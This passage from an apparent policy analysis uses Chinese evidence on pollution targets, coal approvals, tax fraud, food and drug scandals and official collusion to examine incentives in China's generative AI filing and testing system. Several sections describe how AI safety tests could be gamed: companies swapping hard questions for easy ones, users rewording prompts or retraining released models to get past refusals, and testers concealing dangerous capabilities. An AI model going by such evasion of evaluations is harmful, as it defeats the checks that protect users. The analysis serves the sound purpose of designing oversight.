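Several further results point to promotion as the cause. The productivity gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and opened in 2003, when the targets began. It did not appear in industries that pollute little. It was large in cities whose party secretary, the most senior local leader, was young enough to be promoted. Where the secretary was close to 57, the age at which an unwritten rule ends most such leaders' chances of promotion, the gap was small and statistically insignificant. It also faded beyond about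 five kilometers upstream, where pollution has time to disperse before it reaches the monitor.

Local governments also charged upstream firms more in pollution fees than neighboring downstream firms in the same industry, although the upstream firms emitted less. The gap between upstream and downstream firms was wider around automatic stations than around those where technicians took the readings by hand, which suggests that some officials had been altering readings instead of cleaning the water.

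These figures compare neighboring firms, so they do not mean that the targets halved China's water pollution. National industrial COD emissions fell by 27.6% between 2000 and 2007, and much of that drop came from firms farther from the stations. The targets therefore did some good beyond the places where officials had most reason to act, but enforcement was strictest where it would change a station's readings.

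It was also uneven between firms. He et al. found no significant effect on firms with fewer than 50 employees or on state-owned companies, though their sample of state-owned companies was small. *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint*, by Maurel and Pernet, similarly found that private firms made most of the cuts in sulfur dioxide pollution, and that sectors dominated by state-owned companies responded less to the targets. Officials under pressure to show results seem to have pressed hardest on firms that were large enough to affect those results and lacked the power to resist.

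### Pollutants with and without a target

The river monitors show a gap between places. There can also be a gap between pollutants measured at the same station when only one of them affects local leaders' careers. The Eleventh Five-Year Plan (2006–2010) set binding national targets for cutting chemical oxygen demand (COD) and sulfur dioxide. The central government threatened to discipline or remove local leaders who missed them, and in 2007 it announced that these cuts would outweigh all of a leader's other achievements.

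*Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015) examined rivers that cross provincial borders, using data from 499 stations from 2004 to 2010. Leaders had little reason to clean up water that was about to leave their province until the new rules also held them responsible for readings at the border. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015), chemical oxygen demand (COD) at border stations averaged 12.6 milligrams per liter before the reform, about 70% higher than inside the provinces. After the reform, it fell by about 2 milligrams per liter more at the borders than elsewhere.

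That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Average COD across all stations fell by 45% between 2004 and 2010. If every station had improved by the same 45%, the border average would have fallen by about 2.3 milligrams per liter more than the interior average because it started higher. The case for extra effort at the borders therefore depends more on what else happened there.

One piece of evidence is the location of paper and pulp mills, which produced almost a third of industrial COD but only about 2.5% of industrial output. An earlier version of the study, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (2013), compared mills that opened in 2003–2005 with those that opened in 2006–2008. The later mills were farther from the border stations, but not from stations inside provinces. Local governments zone industrial land, so they could have steered the mills away.

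The working paper also sorted border stations by whether the provincial party secretaries on the two sides were 60 or younger, and therefore had more of a career ahead of them. By 2010, with economic growth held constant, COD had fallen by 19.8 milligrams per liter where both secretaries were 60 or younger, by 3.4 where only one was, and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 where neither was. The first figure depends on an unusually large adjustment for growth in that group, so the order of the three declines is more reliable than their sizes. The ages of governors, who rank below the secretaries, made less difference.

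This is surprising because provincial leaders' promotions seem to depend least on performance. One possible explanation is that the plan also threatened to remove them. Even leaders who depend on patrons for promotion have good reason to meet a binding target if they can lose their posts for missing it.

The working paper also tested seven measures of water quality that had no target. These included petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol, which are more harmful to health than COD, but none of the four fell significantly faster at the borders than elsewhere. Chen, Kahn and colleagues describe the same weakness on the Yangtze in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*. Regulation there focused on COD and gave local officials little reason to spend money on reducing petroleum and other untargeted pollutants.

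More dissolved oxygen generally means cleaner water, but the working paper treats a relative rise at the borders in 2009 and 2010 as a worsening. Organic waste uses up oxygen as it decays, so this improvement may well be a side effect of cutting COD. Another untargeted measure, biochemical oxygen demand, also reflects organic waste and should have improved too. It showed no measurable improvement, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a relative fall of almost 3 milligrams per liter by 2010.

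The untargeted pollutants did not get worse either. Average petroleum concentrations across all stations fell from 0.17 to 0.06 between 2004 and 2010. But officials do not seem to have made any extra effort on them at the borders. In the multitasking model, most of the untargeted pollutants look like the case in which duties do not affect each other, while dissolved oxygen looks like the case in which work on one duty helps the other. These data show little sign that officials took effort away from the untargeted pollutants to meet the COD target.

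### Whether officials give up growth

Local leaders' responses to a target reveal more about their incentives when they have to choose between the target and economic growth than when the target is easy to meet. *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) studied this choice after late 2005, when the central government made cuts in sulfur dioxide the main criterion for judging the mayors and party secretaries of prefecture-level cities.

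A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed in places more and less exposed to a policy, found that the new promotion criterion caused a significant fall in both sulfur dioxide emissions and GDP growth. Leaders in the Two Control Zones, areas the government had singled out for controlling acid rain and sulfur dioxide, faced tougher reduction goals and were willing to accept slower growth to meet them.

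A firm that cuts its COD emissions by 10% loses about 2% to 4% of its productivity, according to estimates by He and colleagues. They put the total cost of reducing industrial COD between 2000 and 2007 at more than 800 billion yuan.

These findings show that Chinese local leaders will accept economic losses if their superiors make it clear that another result matters more. This contradicts the common assumption that they always put growth first when it conflicts with regulation. But to get this response, the central government had to set numerical targets, rank them above other achievements and threaten dismissal. No comparable numerical target for AI safety is publicly known.

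A program can also meet its overall target without benefiting everyone equally. Chen, Han and colleagues examined the same sulfur dioxide program county by county. Emissions fell by the planned amount on average, and by 14.3% nationally between 2005 and 2010. But for each 1% reduction required of a prefecture, its rural counties cut emissions by 0.71% less than its urban ones, and rural residents became 0.35% more likely than urban residents to report a recent illness.

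Chen, Han and colleagues traced this difference to the prefectures. Neither the central government's goals for provinces nor the provinces' goals for prefectures favored urban areas, but prefectures had to meet a total and could choose where to make the cuts. Rural counties gained no additional output or jobs, and controlling for economic trade-offs hardly changed the result, which is evidence against the explanation that prefectures spared rural industry to protect growth. The multitasking problem therefore does not fully explain how local officials use their discretion.

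### An AI test that scores forbidden content

The national standard for generative AI gives officials a way to measure political content, much as COD readings measure water pollution, but no way to measure dangerous capabilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If officials' careers depend on the test results, the pollution evidence suggests that a provincial office will check carefully for forbidden content and make no special effort to find dangerous capabilities.

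The gap could be worse than it was on the rivers, because different AI tests probably compete for staff. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon requires biologists, and testing whether it can break into computer networks requires security experts. People who write questions about Party history cannot easily do this work. If an office has a fixed budget, more content testing leaves less money for anything else, and under that condition rewarding a measured duty drives out an unmeasured one.

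Some benefits may carry over, as they did with dissolved oxygen. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for extremist propaganda may find it easier to make the model refuse requests for bomb recipes. But a refusal shows only how a model responds to a particular question. A user may get a different answer by rewording the question, or by retraining the model if its developer has released it for download. Refusal rates on a content test could therefore improve steadily while the underlying capabilities grew.

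Because the standard's pass marks apply to averages, provincial offices have the same kind of leeway that prefectures had in meeting a total for sulfur dioxide emissions. An office whose superiors look only at the overall score has little reason to object if a model does badly on one risk.

The analogy between pollution control and AI filing has limits. River monitors measure pollution directly, year after year, whereas the filing test takes place before launch and measures how a model answers a sample of questions. The pollution studies also concern party secretaries, governors and mayors, who could order factories to stop production. Staff at a provincial cyberspace office have narrower jobs, and promotion incentives affect their testing only if their superiors' careers depend on the results. A local leader can more easily point to the number of services that complete filing than to test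 results, and a leader who wants credit for that number would prefer tests that more companies pass.

Officials' behavior also depends on how well they can predict the measurement. In the model Kahn and colleagues used to explain their results, a leader at a provincial border cuts pollution by more than the target requires, because the reading there also depends on what the neighboring province does. A leader who misses the target loses a promotion, so some extra reduction is worth the lost output. A provincial office that cannot predict which questions the CAC will ask is in a similar position. If it is penalized when an AI model fails in Beijing, it has a reason to test more widely than the standard requires, but only on the subjects it expects the CAC to raise.

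The central government can expand what it measures. According to the American Economic Association, the next five-year plan, which began in 2011, added targets for the neglected river pollutants. Measuring mercury in water was already routine by then. To add targets for dangerous AI capabilities, the CAC would need a test whose results it could compare across provinces and verify itself.

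## Growth targets, and the evidence from industrial approvals

A growth target is a numerical economic goal for a locality, such as 8% GDP growth in a year, that superiors use to judge its leaders. It creates a different pressure from the promotion tournament, in which leaders have to do better than rivals and cannot know in advance how much growth will be enough. A target gives leaders a figure and a deadline, and anyone can check whether they met it.

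Targets can therefore affect when officials are lenient as well as how lenient they are. A leader who is about to miss a target has a reason to hurry projects through, while one who has already met it can wait. Cao, Weng and colleagues, in *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, found that officials relaxed in this way when the targets were for air quality. In daily data from Chinese prefectures, the air became significantly worse once a prefecture was sure to meet its target. When a prefecture was certain to miss, the air tended to improve, so officials did not simply give up.

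### Why targets rise on the way down

Growth targets in China have been guidelines rather than binding orders since the planned economy ended. The central government announces its target first, followed by the provinces and then the cities, and the figure usually rises at each step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Target Setting in Tournaments*, compared five-year plans from 1986 onwards and found that provincial targets were generally 10% to 30% higher than the national one. Between 2004 and 2015, cities' annual targets were another two to three percentage points above those of their provinces. In the 2000s, cities therefore aimed about four to six points above the national target, so a national target of 7% would mean a city target of 11% to 13%.

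Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a leader's chance of promotion is their score divided by the total of all contestants' scores. In a simple version, the score is growth minus the target. Suppose two city leaders achieve growth of 10% and 9%. With no target, the first has a 53% chance of promotion (10 out of 19). If the province sets a target of 8%, the scores fall to 2 and 1, and the first leader's chance rises to 67%. The target makes each extra point of growth count for more, even if missing it carries no formal penalty.

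A superior cannot raise the target indefinitely, because leaders who find the contest too demanding will stop trying. The limit depends on the number of contestants. If promotion is worth 100 to a leader and all contestants are equally able, a place in a contest among 31 provinces is worth about 3, and one among 10 cities is worth 10. City leaders will work harder before they give up, so a province can set its cities a higher target than the central government can set the provinces. The model also predicts higher targets in provinces with fewer cities, which matches the data. Two other explanations, that local leaders set high targets to attract support from above or to display loyalty, did not fit all the patterns. The published version (2019) makes the same argument.

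Places with higher targets also grew faster. Electricity consumption, which Li and colleagues used because many economists distrust Chinese GDP figures, also grew faster in provinces with higher targets. This does not prove that the targets caused the growth, since leaders may set high targets when they expect a good year.

Local governments inflate their growth targets less than they used to. In May 2014 Xi Jinping called for a "New Normal" of modest growth, in which GDP would count for less in judging local leaders. Every province set a target above the national one in 2012, but only 84% did in 2016, and from 2015 some set theirs below it. Evidence from earlier years therefore probably overstates the pressure for growth that local leaders face today.

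### Coal plants after the provinces took over approval

Until November 2014, only the central government could approve a coal-fired power station. The State Council, China's cabinet, then handed the decision to the provinces to make approval easier for business. Ren, Branstetter and colleagues (2019), in *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?*, used this change to study how provinces behave when they control approvals. Their data cover 313 projects approved between June 2013 and March 2016, 17 months on either side of the change.

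Before the change, approvals averaged 120 megawatts per province per month. Ren and colleagues estimated that they rose by about 360 megawatts a month afterwards, allowing for profit margins, the operating hours of existing plants, the season and lasting differences between provinces. A second method, better suited to data in which 80% of the monthly entries are zero, put approvals at about three times their earlier level. The estimate was still about three when a journal published the study in 2021, again as *Why has China overinvested in coal power?*

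In 2015, local governments approved nearly 200 gigawatts of coal power, almost a quarter of the country's existing coal capacity. The time between the environment ministry's preliminary approval and the final decision also fell by more than half.

After the change, provinces that mined more coal approved more power stations. Each additional million tons of monthly coal production was associated with 15 more megawatts of approvals a month, while there had been no significant link before the change. The average province mined about 10 million tons a month, so over 30 provinces and 12 months this comes to 54 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the capacity approved in 2015. Building a power station adds to a province's GDP, and the finished plant creates demand for local coal. According to Ren and colleagues, local governments gave more weight to this short-term economic boost than to the long-term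 cost of having too many plants.

The central government soon reversed course. From March 2016 it issued a series of orders to halt new coal plants, and it cancelled or suspended up to 90 gigawatts of projects in 2016 and 2017.

The boom had other causes besides the approval rules. The government shared out operating hours roughly equally among coal plants and fixed the price of their electricity, so a new plant was almost certain to make money, partly by taking business from older ones. The chief executive of one power company told Ren and colleagues that if his firm did not build, others would. Coal prices had also been falling since 2012, while electricity prices fell more slowly, which raised profits. The estimated effect of the handover remained large after accounting for profit margins. But the rules changed everywhere at once, so there are no unaffected provinces for comparison. Some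 of the increase may have come from projects already waiting for central government approval, in which case approvals might have fallen back even without the 2016 orders.

The difference between provinces with and without large coal industries is stronger evidence, because a national event alone would not produce it. But low coal prices hurt the mining provinces most and may have given them a new reason to find customers. Mining companies may also have lobbied for approvals, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

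The figures also do not isolate the effect of growth targets. The analysis includes economic growth but not the targets, and an extra percentage point of growth in the previous year was associated with about 28 more megawatts of approvals a month. If fear of missing a target had been the main motive, slow-growing provinces might have approved the most, although fast-growing provinces also need more electricity. There is therefore good evidence that provinces approved far more than the central government had, and that local industries influenced their decisions, but weaker evidence that targets were the reason.

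The coal boom is also weak evidence about technical safety. The extra plants were a mistake mainly because China did not need them, and each one still had to pass a safety test and a 168-hour trial run before full operation. An AI test checks whether a product is safe, and an official who would approve an unneeded power station might still refuse a dangerous one. With both coal plants and AI products, though, the approving province gains the investment while much of the harm falls on others. The electricity system as a whole pays for surplus plants, and an unsafe chatbot can harm users anywhere in the country.

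The handover also replaced a national decision with a provincial one, whereas an AI filing needs both. Registration is a closer parallel because local offices handle it without a decision by the CAC. If provinces use their discretion to favor local industry, this should be easier to see in registration than in filing.

This evidence does not show that national control is generally better. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, found that industrial policies set from above tend to suit local conditions poorly and do less for industrial growth. Competition between local officials distorted which policies spread, but the economic costs of centralizing policymaking still significantly outweighed the benefits. These results concern growth, so they do not contradict the case for a national check on products whose failures harm people elsewhere.

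### Local vetting for national benefits

Provinces that approved coal plants had to live with the consequences, which gave them some reason to be strict. Local officials have less reason to be strict when they decide who qualifies for a benefit that the national treasury mostly pays for.

One such benefit is a corporate tax rate of 15% for certified high-tech companies. The normal rate was 33% for domestic companies before 2008 and has been 25% since. To qualify, a company must employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and spend a minimum share of its revenue on research. The 2008 reform set that share at 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for those with sales above 200 million yuan.

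Because the lower rate applies to all of a company's taxable profit, crossing the threshold can save the company much more in tax than it spends on the extra research. Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and research spending of 7.5 million, or 2.5% of sales. It needs to report another 1.5 million to reach 3%. If it spends this money on research, it ends up about 1.7 million yuan better off after tax. If it instead relabels 1.5 million yuan of existing management costs as research and is not caught, it gains 3 million.

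Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used corporate tax records to study how companies responded. Many reported research spending just above the threshold for their size, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds. Relabeling other expenses as research would produce this pattern, because Chinese accounts record research as a type of administrative expense. Chen, Liu and colleagues fitted a model of companies' choices to the data and estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabeled and the rest was real. They also estimated that doubling real research raised productivity by 9%.

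Before 2008, local science and technology authorities certified the companies. That year, a joint review by the national science ministry, the finance ministry and the tax authority replaced local certification. Chen, Liu and colleagues describe this change as an improvement in enforcement, but companies were still clustering just above the thresholds in 2011, so national involvement did not end the problem. The study cannot show how much more lenient the local certifiers had been, because the thresholds and tax rates also changed in 2008.

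In one of the study's simulations, when relabeling is easy, a tax cut with a threshold can encourage real research at a lower cost than a credit open to every company, because the government can concentrate its audits on fewer applicants. A similar argument about scarce reviewers would support the CAC's reported idea of reserving the full filing procedure for high-risk models, provided that officials can identify them.

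AI filing also has thresholds, such as the requirement that 90% of a model's answers be safe. Companies write the question banks used to assess their own models, so a company whose model scores 88% can either make the model safer or replace some of the harder questions with easier ones. If the CAC published the scores, researchers could check whether unusually many fell just above 90%. Questions written by officials limit this manipulation because companies cannot choose them.

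Subsidies for electric vehicles led to cruder cheating. Manufacturers claimed national money for each vehicle they sold, and local departments checked the claims before sending them to higher authorities. In September 2016 the Ministry of Finance named five companies that had made improper claims worth about 1 billion yuan. One of them, the Suzhou bus maker Gemsea, had faked the production and sale of more than 1,000 vehicles. The frauds alone do not establish why the local checks failed. Officials may have ignored the signs to protect a local manufacturer, or they may have trusted forged documents.

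### How local governments came to reward AI filings

Local governments issue most of China's industrial policy documents. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to sort about 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and identified some 770,000 that set out industrial policies. The central government issued 13% of them, provinces 45% and cities 39%, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford University research center. Subsidies appeared in 48% of the cities' policies and 25% of the central government's. These figures count documents and do not measure how much each level spends.

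Almost half of the policies set targets. Cities tended to support the industries that higher levels of government favored, especially where city leaders faced more competition for promotion, and this tendency has grown since 2013. Cities that copied pioneers attracted smaller and less productive firms. Fang and colleagues also link this imitation to overcapacity, the same problem that followed the coal approvals.

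The data end before generative AI filing began, but local AI policies since then follow the same pattern. Several places now pay companies for completing a filing, or give better terms to those that have completed one. The best-documented case is Hangzhou, home to many AI companies, where the city government (2024) published its terms in July 2024. The Zhuhai city government (2025) proposed a similar incentive in a draft in March 2025. The trade news site Laoyaoba reprinted the rules of Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou. The Shenzhen Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau has set out terms for companies that buy services built on filed models.

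| Place | What qualifies | Maximum support |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | The CAC files a company's own generative AI model | 500,000 yuan, once, based on the cost of testing and related work |
| Haizhu district, Guangzhou | A company completes its first generative AI filing | 1 million yuan, once |
| Zhuhai (draft) | A company has a filing | 60% of computing costs instead of 50%, up to 10 million yuan a year |
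| Shenzhen | A company buys services built on a model filed with the CAC | Normally 1 million yuan a year, and never more than 2 million |

A filing can be worth more than the one-off awards. Under Zhuhai's draft, a company that spends 10 million yuan a year on computing could receive up to 5 million without a filing and 6 million with one, so the filing would be worth up to 1 million yuan a year. In Haizhu, a company that has filed a model can also claim help with rent for a new subsidiary. Shenzhen's vouchers go to customers instead of developers, which gives developers a commercial reason to file. The city planned to spend up to 100 million yuan a year on them, according to Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases ‘vouchers’ to support AI research and development* (2024).

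Pi and colleagues write that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. They use one term for several procedures, so it is unclear whether the payment is for a full filing or for an entry in the older algorithm register, which is largely a formality. This affects how much we can infer about testing from the payment. Haizhu pays at most 200,000 yuan for an entry in the older register, a fifth of its award for a generative AI filing. Shenzhen's voucher rules also contain a 1 million yuan figure, but it is the normal annual limit for a company that buys AI services.

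Hangzhou pays a company only after the CAC has approved its model, so these payments do not directly reward lax testing. If the province passes a poor model, the company gets the award only if the CAC misses the fault too. Hangzhou bases the amount on what the company spent on testing, which may encourage more careful preparation, but a company that tests thoroughly and fails gets nothing. The awards may also attract weaker applicants, and the provincial office would then need to reject more of them to keep the same standard.

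The effect on officials is less direct but may matter more. Hangzhou's document names the city's cyberspace office and its economy and information technology bureau as the two bodies responsible for the award. The cyberspace office is a lower branch of the same system as the provincial office that tests the models. Once a city has promised to support filings, the number of filings becomes an obvious way to judge whether the policy has worked, and each approval brings officials more credit. This raises B, the benefit of approval, in the simple rule for a local official's decision. If B rises by half, the highest risk of a traceable failure that the official will accept also rises by half, for example from 10% to 15%.

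No public document sets a numerical target for filings comparable to a growth target. But a published ranking can have a similar effect, and Beijing regularly announces its position. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* (January 2026) reports that the city has more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. It cites this figure, 1.439 billion registered users and 746 million model requests a day as evidence of the city's progress in the digital economy.

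Officials have also presented individual approvals as achievements. When a voice assistant for Mercedes-Benz cars completed its filing in 2025, the city announced it as Beijing's first approval of a model from a foreign-invested company. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) states that Beijing had "recommended" the model before several national authorities reviewed it. "Recommended" describes the role of a sponsor more than an examiner, though it may only be a loose translation of the term for routinely sending a case to the CAC.

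Beijing is a better place than Hangzhou to look for divided loyalties because it is a province-level city, so its municipal cyberspace office does the provincial testing itself. Many of China's leading AI developers are based in Beijing, so its high share of filings is not in itself a sign of lax testing. Lax testing would be more plausible if Beijing's share of filings grew faster than its share of AI development, though the latter is harder to measure.

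### Whether faster filing means weaker testing

Officials from Beijing's cyberspace office took part in a February 2026 city press conference on building a "global benchmark" for the digital economy. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that the city had cut the average filing time from four months to two through a new one-on-one guidance system for companies. Officials said the guidance had helped 54 models complete filing and 43 products complete registration. By then, Beijing had 216 filed models, up from 163 in November 2025.

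The approval time for coal plants also halved, and the number of approvals rose so much that the central government intervened. Beijing's shorter AI filing times could likewise reflect weaker testing, but they could also reflect better preparation by companies, because the filing time includes the time a company spends correcting faults and resubmitting.

Suppose each attempt at the provincial office takes a month and the CAC then needs another month. If companies have a one-in-three chance of passing on each attempt, they need three attempts on average, so the whole process takes an average of four months. That average would fall to two months if guidance prepared every company to pass the same test the first time, or if the office stopped rejecting anyone.

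The reported figures also leave out when officials start counting. If they count from the day a company formally submits its papers, guidance before that day could shorten the official time even if the whole process takes just as long. The mix of applicants may also have changed. In January 2026, 109 of Beijing's filed models were adaptations of models that had already completed filing, and 92 were independently developed. Adapted models may need fewer corrections because their developers start from a model officials have already examined. If so, a growing share of them would lower the average time even if nothing else changed.

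National changes could have helped too. The standard that took effect in November 2025 gave companies specific numbers of questions and pass marks to work towards, which should have reduced the guessing that earlier applicants described. The filing time also includes the CAC's own review, which a provincial office cannot shorten by making its own test easier.

For these reasons, the faster filing time is only weak evidence of laxer testing. Better guidance and clearer rules could explain it. Officials would want both anyway, because delay holds back safe products as well as unsafe ones. But the average filing time would fall whether companies had made their models safer or had only learned what the tester would ask.

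The number of cases the CAC sends back from each province would be more informative. If Beijing had weakened its test, more of its cases should fail at the national level, assuming the CAC had not relaxed its test as well. If companies had become better prepared, fewer cases should fail at both levels. The government does not publish the number of failures at either level, but the CAC must know how many of Beijing's cases it has rejected and could compare the periods before and after the guidance began.

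## Concealment by local officials and firms, and the evidence from food and medicines

The number of cases the CAC sends back is informative only if provincial offices tell the CAC what they find. Concealment, which researchers usually call collusion, means that local officials or firms hide a known problem from higher authorities. It is easy to confuse with other failures because they also result in a file that shows no problem.

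Suppose a model will explain how to build a bomb if a user asks in the right way. A provincial tester who discovers this and leaves it out of the report is concealing it. A tester who takes money to pass the model is accepting a bribe, and may never have examined the model. A tester who stops after ten questions has made too little effort, and one who reads the answer without realizing that the bomb would work lacks skill. Training would help the tester who lacks skill, but not the one who concealed the result.

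### Tirole's model of collusion

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the French economist Jean Tirole described an organization with three parties. A principal wants a job done well but cannot watch it being done. An agent does the job, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In AI filing, the CAC is the principal, the company is the agent and the provincial office is the supervisor.

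The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent and sometimes finds nothing. Tirole assumed that the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. For example, a tester can delete the record of a bad answer but would struggle to fake such a record, because the CAC could put the same question to the model. If the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent may offer the supervisor something in return for reporting that it found nothing. The principal cannot distinguish this report from an honest one.

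Tirole's solution is to make reporting at least as valuable to the supervisor as silence. Suppose hiding a fault is worth 10 to a company, but the official receives favors worth only 3 because the company cannot pay openly and must use indirect favors. If nobody would ever discover the concealment, the official needs a reward of at least 3 for each fault reported. If the CAC re-tests models, a penalty can replace the reward. The penalty must be at least 30 if re-tests expose one in ten concealed faults, but only 6 if they expose half.

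The principal can also reduce what the agent gains by staying silent. The filing procedure does this to some extent by letting companies correct faults and resubmit. Hiding a fault then saves a company only time and repair work, unless the company does not know how to repair it.

An agent can also pay the supervisor not to look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and the cost of supervision to Tirole's model, and shows that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. AI testing meets that condition for forbidden political content, which a tester can find in an afternoon, but probably not for dangerous capabilities, which take specialists and time to find. An office that prefers not to know about such capabilities can avoid finding them by not hiring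 the specialists.

The CAC could not detect concealment from the number of faults that provinces report. Suppose 30 of every 100 models are unsafe. An office that finds 70% of them and hides half of those will report 10 or 11, the same number as an honest office that finds only 35%.

### Why officials shield one another without payment

In Tirole's model, the agent has to pay the supervisor to keep quiet, but Chinese officials often have their own reasons to do so. In *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China* (2009), the sociologist Xueguang Zhou studied how lower levels of government cooperate to deal with inspectors from above. A township official told him that when a provincial team came to check compliance with birth limits, city officials warned the counties, which warned the townships. Once the team set off, officials phoned ahead with its route and license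 plate number. Village cadres watched the roads from early morning, and when the car appeared, any babies born in breach of the limits were moved out of the village.

Which officials worked together depended on who was inspecting. City, county and township officials cooperated when a provincial team came, but county and township officials worked together against the city when it was the inspector. Officials who hid problems one day might be looking for them the next, so they understood both roles.

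Zhou gives three reasons why this behavior is so common. National policies are uniform and often do not fit local conditions, so superiors tolerate flexibility, which also makes evasion easier to hide. Officials rely on personal ties to protect them if something goes wrong. And the central government has attached strong rewards and penalties to targets that local governments often cannot meet, so managing the inspection is easier than carrying out the policy. One county scored its birth-control work out of 1,000 points, with 200 for meeting the fertility target and 10 for reporting information upward.

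A rule of joint responsibility makes concealment worse. When inspectors find a serious problem, the official in charge, the local chief executive and the supervising agency all face punishment. The rule is supposed to make supervisors watch their subordinates more closely, but it also gives them a reason to hide their subordinates' failures. Suppose a supervisor would lose 4 units by reporting a failure, and 10 if superiors discovered both the failure and a cover-up. The supervisor would then do better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery was above 40%.

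A provincial cyberspace office loses little by reporting faults it finds when it first tests a new model, because the company is responsible for them and nobody has approved the model yet. After launch, a fault also reflects on the office that approved the model. The office therefore has a stronger incentive to conceal faults in later reviews, such as the yearly checks on AI companions, than in the first test.

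Zhou's evidence comes mainly from his fieldwork in counties, townships and villages. He argues that the same logic applies at higher levels, since a province is also a local government when the inspectors come from Beijing. But his interviews can only show how collusion works, not how often provinces engage in it. O'Brien wrote in a published reply that if such alliances are open and routine, and government could not function without them, then scholars who treat every gap between policy and practice as a failure may be taking the central government's announcements too literally. The same caution applies to AI filing, because the CAC may be content with some leniency that looks like evasion from outside.

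### The melamine milk scandal

In 2008 Chinese dairy suppliers were adding melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, to milk so that it would pass quality tests. Watering down milk reduces its protein, but the nitrogen in melamine raises the protein reading again. Babies who drank the contaminated formula developed kidney stones and kidney failure. At least six children died and 300,000 became ill, according to DW's *China Sentences Two to Death over Melamine Scandal* (2009).

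Sanlu, a large dairy firm in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, was at the center of the scandal. Inspectors found the highest melamine levels in its formula, yet the company was on a national list of trusted brands whose products were exempt from inspection (Zhao and Lim, *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal*, 2008). The government created the exemption in 2000 to help makers of high-quality, competitive products, and withdrew it for certain foods during the scandal (Dairy Foods, *Chinese milk scandal broadens*, 2008).

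The dates in the table come from Zhao and Lim, Just Food's report of the State Council's findings, and the South China Morning Post's *Complaints were received in June but nothing was done* (2008).

| Date | Who learned of the problem, and what happened |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Sanlu receives complaints that its formula is making babies ill |
| June 2008 | Sanlu identifies melamine in its products |
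| 30 June | An inquiry about the formula is on the national inspection agency's website; the agency says it will investigate only if it receives more information |
| 2 August | Sanlu tells the city government; Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owns 43% of Sanlu, also learns of the problem |
| 5 September | Fonterra tells the New Zealand government, which then alerts Beijing |
| 8 September | A newspaper in Gansu province reports babies with kidney stones, without naming Sanlu |
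| 8 or 9 September | The city tells the Hebei provincial government |
| 10 September | The province tells the central government |
| 11 September | Officials name Sanlu's formula |

The city held the information for more than five weeks before reporting it to the province, which passed it on within a day or two. Zhao and Lim date the city's report to 9 September, but the South China Morning Post quotes a vice-governor of Hebei as telling reporters that it arrived on 8 September. By then the story was already in a newspaper and foreign diplomats were involved, so the province's speed does not prove that it was more honest. It might also have waited if it had heard in early August.

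The city later apologized, saying it "did not entirely comprehend" the problem and had underestimated the consequences. Zhang Qianfan, a law professor at Peking University who quoted the apology, thought the city had kept quiet to protect a local company. The evidence favors his explanation. Fonterra began pushing for a public recall on 2 August and also approached the city government directly, so officials heard about the danger from two sources. Zhao and Lim say local officials blocked the recall. State media also reported that Sanlu had asked the government to help cover up the extent of the problem (Quality Assurance Magazine, *China milk scandal firm asked for cover up help*).

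Local governments rely on large firms such as Sanlu for the jobs and tax revenue that pay for schools, healthcare and pensions. Zhao and Lim add that a public warning would have mostly benefited consumers outside the city, while the city would have borne the cost to the company.

National politics also contributed to the concealment. The city learned of the contamination six days before the Beijing Olympics opened. China Digital Times describes a reported propaganda directive on coverage of the Games that put all food safety stories off limits. If the directive is genuine, city officials could reasonably have believed that the central government did not want to hear about the contamination that August.

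Concealment explains why Sanlu's formula stayed on sale for weeks after officials knew it was dangerous, but not how the melamine got into the milk. Sanlu bought milk from independent collection stations, which the agriculture minister admitted nobody regulated. National inspections of 109 dairy companies found melamine in formula from 21 besides Sanlu, and a cover-up in one city cannot account for contamination in so many companies.

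Like Sanlu's exemption, the lighter AI rules for updated models and registered applications reduce checks because of an earlier approval. If a fault appears later, the company and perhaps the local office will probably learn of it first.

### The conversion of provincial drug approvals

The closest precedent for layered review of AI models is the approval of medicines in the early 2000s. For years, provincial bureaus had approved drugs under their own secret standards. In 1998 the central government created a national drug agency, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration and headed by Zheng Xiaoyu, a former pharmaceutical executive. The agency took over the approval of new drugs and began to check whether drugs the provinces had already approved met national standards.

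*Regulatory Learning and Its Discontents in China* (Yang, 2013) reports that the office responsible for the conversion had fewer than 20 staff, and that the agency certified 147,900 locally approved drugs as meeting the national standard in one three-month period. If 20 people had done nothing else in that time, each would have handled about 117 drugs a day, or one every four minutes.

The national agency knew that the local approvals were unreliable. Some provinces were widely known to have lowered their standards to help local firms. Applying the national standard would have forced many companies to stop production, and they and the local drug bureaus lobbied hard against it. The agency gave in and lowered the national standard to the local ones in the conversion. An official of the agency later admitted that about 150,000 old approvals, most of the drugs on the register, lacked adequate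 data from clinical trials and pharmaceutical evaluations.

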